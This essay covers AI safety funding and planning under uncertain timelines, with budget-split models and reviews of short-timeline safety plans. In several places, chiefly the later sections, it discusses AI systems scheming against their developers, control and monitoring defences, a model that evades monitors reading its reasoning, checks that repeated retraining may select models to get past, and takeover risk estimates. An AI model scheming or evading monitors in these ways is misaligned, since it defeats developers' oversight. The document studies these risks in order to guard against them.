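Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model started from an estimate that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and assumed that the total was growing by 20% a year. Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt the month after they published, and about half of the community's money disappeared within weeks.

Spending has since risen quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. For comparison, 3% of the $4 billion in the 2022 model would have been $120 million from all funders combined.

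Calculating a spending rate from these figures requires knowing how much capital the funders have. A billion dollars is 5% of $20 billion but 12% of $8.3 billion. Some of the commitments also cover several years, so organisations will spend less than the total in 2026. Still, the old complaint that funders spend at most 3% of their capital may no longer be true.

The timelines in the 2022 model are also out of date. Its shortest case had a median eight years away. Kokotajlo's March median is now about four years away and Ord's is about twelve, so Ord's cautious forecast falls between the model's short and medium cases. All else equal, the model would now imply faster spending under a given forecaster's timeline than it did in 2022.

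Some people nevertheless want large donors to wait. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give only 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. He expects AI investments to grow fast, and thinks donors will later be able to buy research from AI systems that can fully replace human workers. He would still fund the best opportunities now, especially those that help donors spend well later.

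Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A billion dollars might be half of all the philanthropic money available this year, but if everyone waits until their investments have grown tenfold, it could be $10 billion out of a trillion. Manifund also doubts that people will still have much influence by the time AI can replace them completely. Manifund is a funding platform and suggests its own programme as a use for $100 million, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner. Its argument about other donors still holds, because a high return helps a donor much less if everyone else in the field earns it too.

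Both sides agree that some spending now makes later spending more effective. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations and is expanding organisations now because they need time to hire and plan before the money arrives. It considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years. But it also says that its own impact is limited mainly by staff time, which investment returns will not increase.

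### One team's budget

Cook and Corlouer's percentages apply to a funder's whole capital, so a team shouldn't apply them to its own bank account. If the team of ten costs $3 million a year, it would need $25 million to spend only 12% of its capital each year. A funder can hold savings for many teams at once and give them to whichever turns out to need them most.

A team still needs a reserve, so that losing a grant doesn't force it to abandon work halfway. If replacing the grant would take six months and closing down properly another three, nine months of costs, or $2.25 million, would be enough. A team with only one funder should probably hold more, because that funder's problems could threaten all of its funding. Fast grantmaking reduces the need a little. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, though a team can't count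 on every application moving that quickly.

Organisations may also want to ask a funder to set aside money for the last months before transformative AI. Cook expected research spending to achieve very little then, because only a few people inside the companies would have the access they needed. But Chen and colleagues have shown that AI agents can search for safety methods at about $4 an hour, so a team might now be able to use a sudden increase in funding. It would need to have its tests ready and to have already secured computing power and access to good models, or the money would arrive too late to help.

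Longer grants matter most for the five-year programme. A team that has to renew its funding every year can't honestly promise a senior researcher a job for longer than that, and will spend part of each year writing applications. Coefficient Giving recently recommended grants of over $70 million over two years for the safety lab Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A three-year grant would take the programme through hiring and its first useful results, and the team and its funder could then decide whether to pay for the rest. Forethought's advice that funders look towards 2035 supports commitments of this length.

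Hiring takes longer to increase a team's output than its budget suggests. Suppose it takes four months to recruit a researcher, and their future colleagues spend a month of working time on interviews. For the next eight months, the newcomer works at half speed on average and takes up a quarter of a colleague's time. The team gains two months of work over this period but has lost one to recruitment, so after a year it has paid eight months' salary for one extra month of research. If the newcomer then works at full speed without help, the total gain reaches 13 months by the end of the second year.

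If the team started recruiting in January 2027, the new hire would be fully productive in January 2028. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will have arrived by then. So for the six-month monitoring tool, the team should only hire people who can start almost immediately and need little training. For the five-year programme, it should begin recruiting now, because each month of delay also delays all the work that depends on the new staff.

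An organisation could grow too fast. If a team's ten researchers each trained a newcomer at once, the team would gain only ten months of work in the first year, about 8% of its normal output, and would have committed itself to doubling its payroll. Hiring three people first would cost less if the grant did not arrive, and those three could then help train the next group.

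## Dividing effort among horizons

A funder that pays for thirty teams of ten can support the tool, the programme and the new field at once, but it still has to decide how many teams should work on each. Giving each horizon a share of the budget equal to its probability is right only in a special case.

### When to split a budget

Suppose the funder considers three scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within three years, in three to ten years, or later. Each scenario has a probability P and a leverage L, for which the funder might start from estimates like Forethought's. The scenario's weight, w, is P times L. Assume for now that each team's work helps in only one scenario.

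If each extra team does as much good as the one before, returns are constant. The funder can then do more good by moving any team from a lower-weight scenario to a higher-weight one, so it should put every team on the scenario with the highest weight, even if the weights are nearly equal.

But returns to safety work may well diminish, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests. A simple way to represent this is with a logarithm, which means that each doubling of the effort on a scenario adds the same amount of good. If x is the effort on each scenario and B is the whole budget, the funder has to solve

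$$\max \sum_i w_i \ln x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = B$$

A little more effort on scenario i adds good at the rate w_i/x_i. If this rate were higher for one scenario than for another, the funder could gain by moving some effort across, so at the best split the rate is the same for all of them. Effort is therefore proportional to weight:

$$\frac{x_i}{B} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

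The shares match the probabilities only if leverage is also the same in every scenario. Here is an invented example in which it isn't:

| AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Weight | Share, constant returns | Share, logarithmic | Share, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 30% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| In 3–10 years | 40% | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0% | 38% | 39% |
| Later | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0% | 20% | 11% |

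In the last column, good increases with the square root of effort, so four times the effort does twice the good. By the same reasoning, each share is proportional to the square of its weight, which widens the gaps between shares. Returns diminish more slowly than with a logarithm, so the funder has less reason to shift effort away from its best scenario.

All three columns belong to one family of curves, which *Asset allocation*, a set of notes on investing, describes with a single number, γ. Returns are constant if γ is 0 and logarithmic if it is 1. In between, each share is proportional to

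$$w_i^{1/\gamma}$$

Nobody has measured γ for AI safety. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* describes logarithmic returns as a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects and suggests that most causes have closer to constant returns. Near-constant returns would favour concentrating the budget, but the claim is about charity in general. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a company dividing its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, says that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If Cook's guess of 0.3 for the returns to research spending also applied here, γ would be 0.7 and the shares would be 46%, 39% and 15%. Across his 90% interval for those returns, the share for early arrival ranges only from 43% to 53%.

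A funder loses little by choosing the wrong returns curve, as long as it splits the budget. If returns follow a square root, the logarithmic split in the example does 99% as much good as the best split, while spending everything on early arrival does only 71% as much. If returns are constant, the logarithmic split does 85% as much good as the best choice. So a funder who doesn't know the curve should usually divide its money, and needn't spend long deciding whether the first share should be 42% or 50%.

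The forecast makes more difference. With logarithmic returns and the same invented leverage figures, Kokotajlo's March forecast gives 39% to short-horizon work, 45% to medium and 16% to long, if the boundaries are January 2029 and January 2037. Ord's forecast gives roughly 17%, 38% and 45%, assuming a 33% chance of arrival in three to ten years and 57% later. The shares for short- and long-horizon work therefore differ greatly between the two forecasts, but medium-horizon work gets around two-fifths of the budget under both. If, as tlevin suggests, work for early arrival did three times as much good as medium-horizon work and work for late arrival a third as much, Kokotajlo's forecast would instead give 60%, 34% and 6%.

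### One team among many

A team of ten should work on the horizon where one more team would do the most good, rather than divide its own staff by these percentages. That is the horizon with the highest w_i/x_i, where x_i is now the effort of everyone in the field. Returns diminish because the whole field has already done the easier work, and ten people hardly change that.

Small teams also can't split their effort among many projects. Suppose management, fundraising and keeping the computers running take up three people's time on each project. A team of ten would have seven people left for research if it ran one project, four if it ran two, and one if it ran three. The funder with thirty teams can avoid this by giving each team a single project and putting 13 teams on short-horizon work, 11 on medium and 6 on long.

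Large funders already make this distinction for other choices. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* says the funder divides its money among several sets of moral and practical assumptions because it finds more than one plausible, but thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area. Similarly, *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* judges a donor's investments by their effect on the combined portfolio of all altruists, so a donor might sensibly hold something that would be reckless if it were all that altruists held.

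Funding what others neglect can go wrong when funders disagree about how the total should be divided. A comment on *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives an example with stocks and bonds that also works for horizons. Suppose half the funders want the field to do only short-horizon work, and the other half want an even split between short and long. If each group divides its own money in the proportions it wants for the field, 75% goes to short-horizon work. But if the second group sees what the first is doing and gives everything to long-horizon work, the total is split evenly, which is exactly what the second group wanted, and the first group's opinion has no effect. Filling a gap is easier to justify when nobody noticed it than when other funders deliberately left it.

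Delaney thinks people should specialise by career stage, even if they all agree about when transformative AI will arrive. Staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Someone who could fix a company's security this year would waste that opportunity by starting a doctorate, but a 16-year-old gives up no such opportunity by studying. Kinds of work also suit different timelines. Internal policy at an AI company can matter within months, whereas community building and policy work in China or in middle-sized powers matter more on medium and long timelines.

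Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure every plausible timeframe has somebody working on it, but he doesn't think each person needs to cover them all. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one horizon as certain and let everyone else do the same.

### How the field divides its effort now

It is hard to tell whether people are all making the same bet about when transformative AI will arrive. Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks the people already working on AI safety do hedge, and may even have gone further and bet on AI coming early. He says they are likely to underrate work that needs five or more years, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on. Part of his evidence is that he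 sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. But pleas are easier to see than projects, and people may be pleading for short-timeline work because so few are doing it.

Dickens sees the opposite problem. In his review of the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, he finds that much current safety work is most useful if AI is more than 15 years away, and that people put too little effort into work that would help sooner, particularly on policy. Ideally, he says, researchers would spend 10–20 years developing the field and reaching a consensus before advocating for it, but by then it would probably be too late. He wants more people to draft laws and talk to policymakers now. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates, but he did not seriously try to measure how work is divided between research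 and policy.

Ord and Dickens may be describing the same projects. A researcher alarmed by short timelines might write a report on how governments should license AI companies. Ord could count the report as work for early arrival because that possibility motivated it, while Dickens could count it as work for late arrival because a government might take ten years to act on it. Dickens's way of counting is more useful for planning, since the delay before the report has an effect determines whether it helps in time.

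No published figures seem to show how the field divides its staff or money among short, medium and long horizons. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts work by company and research agenda. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* covers 323 events and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, and finds that money and research attention rarely coincide, with one often following the other by years. Neither classification can be converted into horizons, because a single direction can include both a tool that takes months and a theory that takes a decade.

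The timelines that leaders in the field expect are not a reliable guide to the division of effort either. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think advanced AI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Even leaders who expect advanced AI soon may run organisations whose work takes years to have an effect.

This gap in the data matters a great deal to a team choosing its next project. With the weights from the invented example and logarithmic returns, if the field's effort were 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long, as Ord might fear, one more team would do nearly three times as much good on long work as on short work. With the same assumptions, if the split were 20%, 30% and 50%, as Dickens might fear, the team would do more than five times as much good on short work as on long work. Funders could find out which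 split is closer to the truth by asking each organisation they support when it expects people to use its results.

### Work that helps on several timelines

The formula assumes each project helps in only one scenario, which is often false. Delaney thinks policy work with the US government matters on nearly all timelines. The commenter on Ord's essay who favours short timelines expects work aimed at early arrival to be useful even if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

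Suppose that a quarter of all effort on short-horizon work also counted as effort on the medium scenario. In the logarithmic example, the shares would change from 42%, 38% and 20% to 57%, 24% and 20%. Every monitoring tool would also provide some medium-horizon preparation, so the funder would pay for less of that preparation separately.

Medium work can also help if AI arrives early, as when a five-year programme releases results along the way. If a quarter of the effort on medium work counted towards the short scenario, but no short work counted towards the medium one, the shares would be 30%, 50% and 20%. If a quarter carried over in both directions, the shares would be 44%, 36% and 20%, close to the original ones.

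The choice between a logarithm and a square root therefore affects the split less than whether short work carries over better than medium work. The commenter's claim is more plausible for skills than for software built for today's AI systems.

### Plans that do tolerably in every scenario

So far the funder has maximised expected value, which requires a probability for each scenario. Researchers call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. One response is robust decision-making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation helped to develop. They start with several plans, test each against a wide range of possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails, rather than starting with a forecast and calculating the best plan for it. They tend to prefer a plan that does tolerably in nearly all the futures.

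The invented example shows how this differs from maximising expected value. With square-root returns, each plan achieves the following share of what the funder could have achieved by spending everything on the scenario that actually happened:

| Split (short, medium, long) | AI within 3 years | AI in 3–10 years | AI later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
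| 50%, 39%, 11% | 71% | 62% | 33% | 0.64 |
| Equal thirds | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.61 |

The second plan has the highest expected value, but it does poorly if AI arrives late. A funder that insisted on at least half of the best result in every scenario would reject it and choose equal thirds, giving up only 4% of expected value. That loss is worth accepting if the funder has little confidence in its probabilities. Equal thirds would also have a higher expected value than the second plan if the chance of late arrival were above about 39%, rather than the assumed 30%, and on Ord's forecast it is well above 39%.

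Under another cautious rule, minimising regret, the second plan instead does better than equal thirds. This is because the early scenario has the highest leverage in this example, so falling short of the best possible result loses the most value there. A funder that decides to be cautious still has to judge what to be cautious about.

Thresholds are perhaps the most useful part of the robust approach. A funder tempted to spend everything on early arrival can ask how likely early arrival would have to be for that plan to beat the 50%, 39% and 11% split, without estimating exactly how likely it is. In the example the threshold is about 51%, if the remaining probability divides between the other two scenarios as before. Kokotajlo's March forecast and Ord's are both far below that. The threshold is near the middle of the AI Futures Project's November range, so a funder who trusts that forecast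 would need to look more closely. Even at 51%, keeping about 15% of the money for medium and long work would be better than spending everything on early arrival.

Expected value still matters when one option is so much better than the others that it is worth choosing despite a high risk that its results will come too late. A funder that chose only projects that would produce results in every scenario could turn down one as valuable as Giving What We Can.

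*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to prioritise investments that are valuable across scenarios. It recommends that AI companies build safety and evaluation infrastructure that can grow with their systems' abilities, and that funders support research that reduces the uncertainties on which decisions depend. It also warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. An organisation that chose only investments valuable across scenarios could therefore still have nothing in place if transformative AI arrived next year.

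Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) tries to avoid this. It considers a broad range of timelines plausible, including very capable AI before 2030, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place if such AI arrived soon. In computer science, an anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one if it runs longer. A team could apply this idea to the five-year programme by having its best current test ready for companies to use at the end of each year, even if it expects to replace the test later.

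## Plans written for transformative AI within about three years

Several people have written plans in case transformative AI arrives soon, mostly using a method that Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, named "nearcasting" in 2022. A nearcaster supposes that transformative AI will arrive very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and works out what people should do about it.

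Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, applied the method to an imaginary company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma trains its systems on a wide range of tasks by having people approve or disapprove of what the systems do. It also has time for extra safety measures, between six months and two years according to his follow-up, *nearcast based deployment problem analysis*. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. For example, a world much like today's would have to change very suddenly to reach transformative AI within a year, and he thought the real transition would probably be more gradual.

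Specifying these details makes an open-ended question concrete enough for researchers to work on. If Magma will use today's methods next year, its staff can list the safety measures that already exist, ask how each could fail, and decide which to improve first. Nearcasting also focuses on the scenarios that would leave people the least time to react. Researchers can repeat the exercise every few years to see which conclusions have changed.

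Those conclusions can change quickly, because a nearcast goes out of date when the technology changes. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) gave first priority to ensuring that people can read the reasoning AI systems write out before they act. OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", o1, only in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so a plan written in 2022 could hardly have put this first.

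### Hobbhahn's plan

Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. He imagines an AI company telling him that it fully expects to build human-level AI by 2027. The company will carry out his plan but won't accept a delay of more than three months, half the minimum that Magma had.

His other assumptions are cautious too. Researchers make no major breakthroughs in understanding, supervising or aligning AI, so companies have only better versions of today's tools. Governments may make some voluntary commitments compulsory, but they pass no big new laws and sign no major treaties. AI systems keep their current basic design, although people may no longer be able to read their reasoning.

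On these assumptions, Hobbhahn sets two minimum aims. First, by the time an AI system can replace a top researcher, the company must have secured its models and research secrets against thieves and be able to stop a model from copying itself outside the company's systems. He asks for at least the second-highest of five security levels defined in a report by the research organisation RAND. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. It doesn't have to be perfectly trustworthy, as long as people can detect or block whatever it tries. He hopes that such a system could do the equivalent of a hundred years of human safety research in under a year, and that the company would use the results to make the next system safe.

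He divides the work into two layers. The first covers what he considers absolutely necessary, starting with readable reasoning that reflects the system's real reasons for acting. He thinks companies should, if necessary, accept up to twice the running cost to get this in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones. If the reasoning stays readable, the main defence is close monitoring of what AI systems think and do. If it doesn't, the main defence is "control", which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Whichever is the main defence, the other serves as a backup. This switch between defences is one of the few places where the plan prepares for a change in the technology.

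The first layer also includes security, research on when and why models scheme, and tests of whether the defences work. Hobbhahn guesses that building the tests takes at least as much effort as inventing the defences. He suggests analysing 100 million real responses to learn how often models scheme in practice, which only a company with access to those responses could do.

The second layer contains improvements to current training methods, fundamental research, openness about companies' safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. He thinks this work reduces risk substantially but comes after the first layer. For the team of ten, the monitoring tool belongs in the first layer and the five-year research programme mostly in the second. The plan doesn't include the new field.

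Short timelines also change what he asks for within each kind of work. He would like AI companies to have the kind of safety culture that he thinks exists only in militaries today, if anywhere, but he doubts they could build one in time. So he picks out one part of it, asking that a company's leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause and that they actively look for it.

Security is harder to trim in this way. Hobbhahn thinks a company probably couldn't implement everything required for the highest security level in two or three years. Some measures that will matter when AI takes over the research may also take several years to develop, and may not feel urgent until then. A three-year plan can therefore include work that should have started earlier.

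### What the plans postpone

Hobbhahn wants fundamental research to continue, but he thinks trying to work out the fundamentals first is too risky if time is short. He suggests that researchers might do better to write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later than to run many experiments themselves, though he admits that he hasn't thought this through. This suggestion resembles the argument for preparing unfinished research for a handoff.

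Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) postpones even more, and more explicitly. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, assumes that AI able to replace people in any job they can do remotely, if it is possible at all, will probably arrive this decade, in a business and political world not wildly different from today's. He divides the work into three chapters by how capable the best models are.

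In the first chapter, before such AI exists, the company has to stay close to the frontier, make its early systems reasonably trustworthy, and build safeguards that would hold even if a system tried to cause serious harm. It also has to learn how to demonstrate all this to outsiders. In the second chapter, when AI is about as capable as human experts, the company has to find a way to align systems far more capable than people. Bowman expects AI researchers to do much of this work. The third chapter has no tasks. He thinks people are unlikely to recover from a major mistake if the main safety problems remain unsolved by then.

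Some work that seems premature has to start in the first chapter. Bowman wants tests for each level of danger to be ready one level early, because getting a test right takes many attempts. He also recommends a small programme on the welfare of AI systems, because a company that waits for public concern before acting is unlikely to find a position it can defend.

*Putting up Bumpers* (Bowman, Anthropic, 2025) describes how a company might get through the early stages without understanding alignment well. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The company trains a model as best it can, then uses many different methods to look for signs of misalignment (goals its developers did not intend). If it finds any, it tries to identify the cause and retrains from an earlier point. It repeats this until the checks find nothing, and keeps monitoring the model after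 release.

Bowman makes this choice because he thinks researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular training attempt will succeed. As a result, the company largely gives up on principled arguments that its models are safe and relies on the checks instead. How far it can rely on them depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model, and each of six checks catches half of the dangerous models but never rejects a safe one. If the checks fail independently, one dangerous model in 64 gets past all six, and a model that passes has about a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. If all six share the same blind spot, half the dangerous models get through, and that chance rises to about 33%.

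Repetition weakens the checks further, because each round favours models that can get past them. Anthropic considers it plausible that a full set of excellent checks could hold up over thousands of rounds, but warns that with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds could end in failure. Hobbhahn recognises a similar weakness in his own plan, which combines different defences without evidence that each covers for the others' failures. He would like experiments to test whether they do, and a small outside team could run some of these within a year.

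The approach stops being reliable once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning, because they might get round the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Like *The Checklist*, it relies on earlier AI systems having sped up safety research by then.

Leaving work to AI is the largest gamble in these plans, though the short horizon leaves little alternative. Much of that work requires judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good evaluations are what Hobbhahn's first layer and Bowman's first chapter need most.

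All these plans are also written from a developer's point of view. Joshua Clymer, who had commented on Hobbhahn's draft, published another later in January 2025, written for a hypothetical developer. A team outside the companies can't decide how those companies train their models or how long they delay a release. It can build tests and monitoring tools, but these help only if a company adopts them.

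### Objections and replies

Readers of Hobbhahn's plan raised two main objections. One came from a commenter, Akash, who pointed out that a plan which assumes governments won't react in time leaves out any work that might make them react. Akash suggested showing officials what dangerous AI can do, finding and training the people best placed to explain the risks to them, and preparing governments for emergencies. Someone could also work out what the other companies should do if one of them gained an insurmountable lead, or prepare detailed proposals in case governments suddenly became worried.

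Akash thought nobody could be confident that the US government was very unlikely to get involved if time was short. ChatGPT had led to far more government involvement than many people expected, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a similar plan with governance as the main lever. Neither thought the two plans were incompatible.

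Assuming the worst about governments is sensible when a company is deciding how strong its own safeguards must be, but much less so when a team is deciding what to work on, because it gives every policy project a value of zero in advance. Hobbhahn's plan also depends on government more than its assumptions suggest, since he expects the US government and military to protect the leading project. Another commenter argued that the security level he asks for would not stop the most capable states if they made stealing the models a top priority. A company would probably need heavy government investment to be safe from them.

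One company's safety measures also can't stop other developers from building unsafe AI. A reader noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out. If rivals remained that close, the first company to make its AI safe would have about nine weeks to ensure that nobody else built an unsafe one, and the plan doesn't explain how the company would do that.

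The other main objection was that Hobbhahn had overstated how much is necessary. He had written that any plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. One commenter thought that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first AI that speeds up safety research from scheming successfully, even without control as a backup. The commenter also thought that things might turn out well without the required level of security, if only by luck. Hobbhahn accepted the point and said he had meant that leaving these measures out would clearly exceed the risk that humanity should take, a limit far below certain catastrophe.

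If the plan had six essential measures, each with an independent 70% chance of being ready in time, it would have only a 12% chance of success. Raising one measure's chance to 80% would increase the total to just 13%. If each measure instead removes some risk by itself, a team can choose whichever offers the greatest reduction for its effort, and its work will reduce risk even if other people don't finish theirs. Hobbhahn's reply supports the second view, which makes his list much more useful to a small organisation.

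Even good monitoring reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. Another commenter worried that competition might push companies or governments to keep using a model after they had caught it scheming. Hobbhahn's plan partly addresses this by asking leaders to agree in advance on what would make them pause, but only in its second layer. There is a good case for moving this request to the first layer, since it takes little effort and much of that layer is useless without it.

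### Hobbhahn's expectations and what happened

Hobbhahn also gave his median expectations for what AI would be able to do each year, though he asked readers only to accept that they were plausible, with a probability above about 10%.

| Year | Machine-learning engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Reliably does tasks that take people 2–4 hours | Sometimes produces a paper good enough for a conference workshop |
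| 2026 | Reliably does 8-hour tasks | Sometimes produces a paper that a leading conference would accept |
| 2027 | | Can replace a top researcher at an AI company |

Hobbhahn expected the papers only if people worked hard to get the best out of the models. He didn't say what success rate counts as "reliably", and whether he was right about 2025 depends on it. METR's figures, as given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), show that in August 2025 GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, but only 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lee's account implies that GPT-5.2, released in December, managed about six hours on METR's usual 50% measure. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% in early 2026. So Hobbhahn was right about 2025 if "reliably" means half the time, and a few months early if it means 80% of the time.

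METR's tasks cover software in general, so they match his machine-learning tasks only loosely. The estimates are also rough. Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes.

His engineering expectation for 2026 also seems to have come true on the same kind of measure. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a press account of these results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify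 SWE tasks* estimates that AI systems can do easy-to-check software tasks about 20 times longer than the tasks they can do in METR's collection.

Results from real work inside AI companies are very different. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's own figures. The company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They do well at monitoring training runs (79%) but badly at building environments for training and testing models (29%), which is closer to what Hobbhahn meant by engineering. By this standard, even his expectation for 2025 has not yet come true.

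Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of real tasks only when the tasks are short, around 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already accounts for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

These figures don't contradict METR's, because the two measure hours differently. A company's tasks often depend on other people and on goals that change along the way, while METR's are clear-cut. Naam also notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times, so an eight-hour task in METR's collection could take a specialist less than an hour. OpenAI's figures could also understate progress if staff give agents harder work as the models improve. Hobbhahn's wording fits either kind of measure, so progress was roughly on his schedule by one and well behind it by the other.

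No published test seems to check Hobbhahn's expectations about research papers directly. The closest is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which graders rejected both of the AI-written papers they read. But Hobbhahn predicted only occasional success, which two failures can't rule out. AI also falls short on less ambitious work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

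His expectation for 2027 could still come true. OpenAI's staff attribute most of the key ideas behind its latest models to people and believe they are still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them was not at all sure this would last. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests, the model is also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage, but thezvi expects that reading the reasoning will soon be of little use, if it isn't already. Companies may therefore have to rely on control, Hobbhahn's backup, sooner than he hoped.

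AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that, in the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI had progressed at 58–66% of the pace forecast, which was similar to Hobbhahn's. If Hobbhahn's schedule slipped by the same proportion, the AI he expected by the end of 2027 would arrive between mid-2029 and early 2030. A five-year programme that began when he published his plan would finish in January 2030, perhaps just in time to be useful. An organisation that followed the plan strictly would have given that programme low priority. It couldn't have counted on the extra time, and AI Futures Project has since brought its own dates forward again. But the organisation could have started the programme's slow parts while most of its staff worked on the first layer.

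## Plans tied to capability milestones instead of dates

Hobbhahn wanted certain safeguards in place by the time an AI system can replace a top researcher, which he expected to happen in 2027. If it happens in 2030, most of the safeguards will still make sense, but his schedule won't. A planner can avoid this problem by starting each phase at a capability milestone, a measured level of AI ability, instead of in a set year. Bowman's three chapters already work roughly like this.

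The team of ten might decide to build its monitoring tool now, start testing how agents behave over several days once agents can reliably do a week's work, and have agents run most of its experiments once they can recover from a failed approach. The order of these steps is the same whether AI reaches the milestones in 2027 or 2035. Kokotajlo and Ord, whose median forecasts in March were eight years apart, could agree on a plan like this without settling their disagreement about timing.

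### The four phases of the AI 2040 roadmap

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group means it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's members think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The scenario has dates throughout, but the alignment roadmap that comes with it, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, is organised by capability.

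The roadmap assumes less favourable conditions than the scenario. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, from A to E, each assuming a weaker commitment to dealing with misalignment risk than the one before. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *AI 2040* describes a Plan A, with roughly a decade of slower and more open development, as Kokotajlo explained to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The roadmap assumes Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and its leaders are willing to slow down for several months.

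| Phase | Starts when | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already started | Get ready while AI is too weak to be a major threat or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes AI research labour more than three times as productive | Prevent serious harm from systems that may be scheming, and get useful safety work out of them |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to run the project, if people could trust it | Spend most of the lead on making AI trustworthy |
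| After handoff | The company puts AI in charge | AI systems develop their successors and make the strategic decisions |

An alternative definition of the milestone that ends preparation is AI that can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company would have done remotely in early 2025. Fixing the year is sensible because the job changes as engineers give tasks to AI, so a milestone tied to the current job would keep moving. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level "initial transformative AI", but it is well short of AI that changes civilisation.

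The pause starts by default when AI could automate both AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. A company that waits until then gets more help from AI during its pause, which is a good reason to wait only if the danger before that point is fairly low. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause sooner if the company might lose control sooner, or if its lead were large enough to let it pause for longer. Fast progress by rivals would shorten the pause, and signs of scheming would lengthen it.

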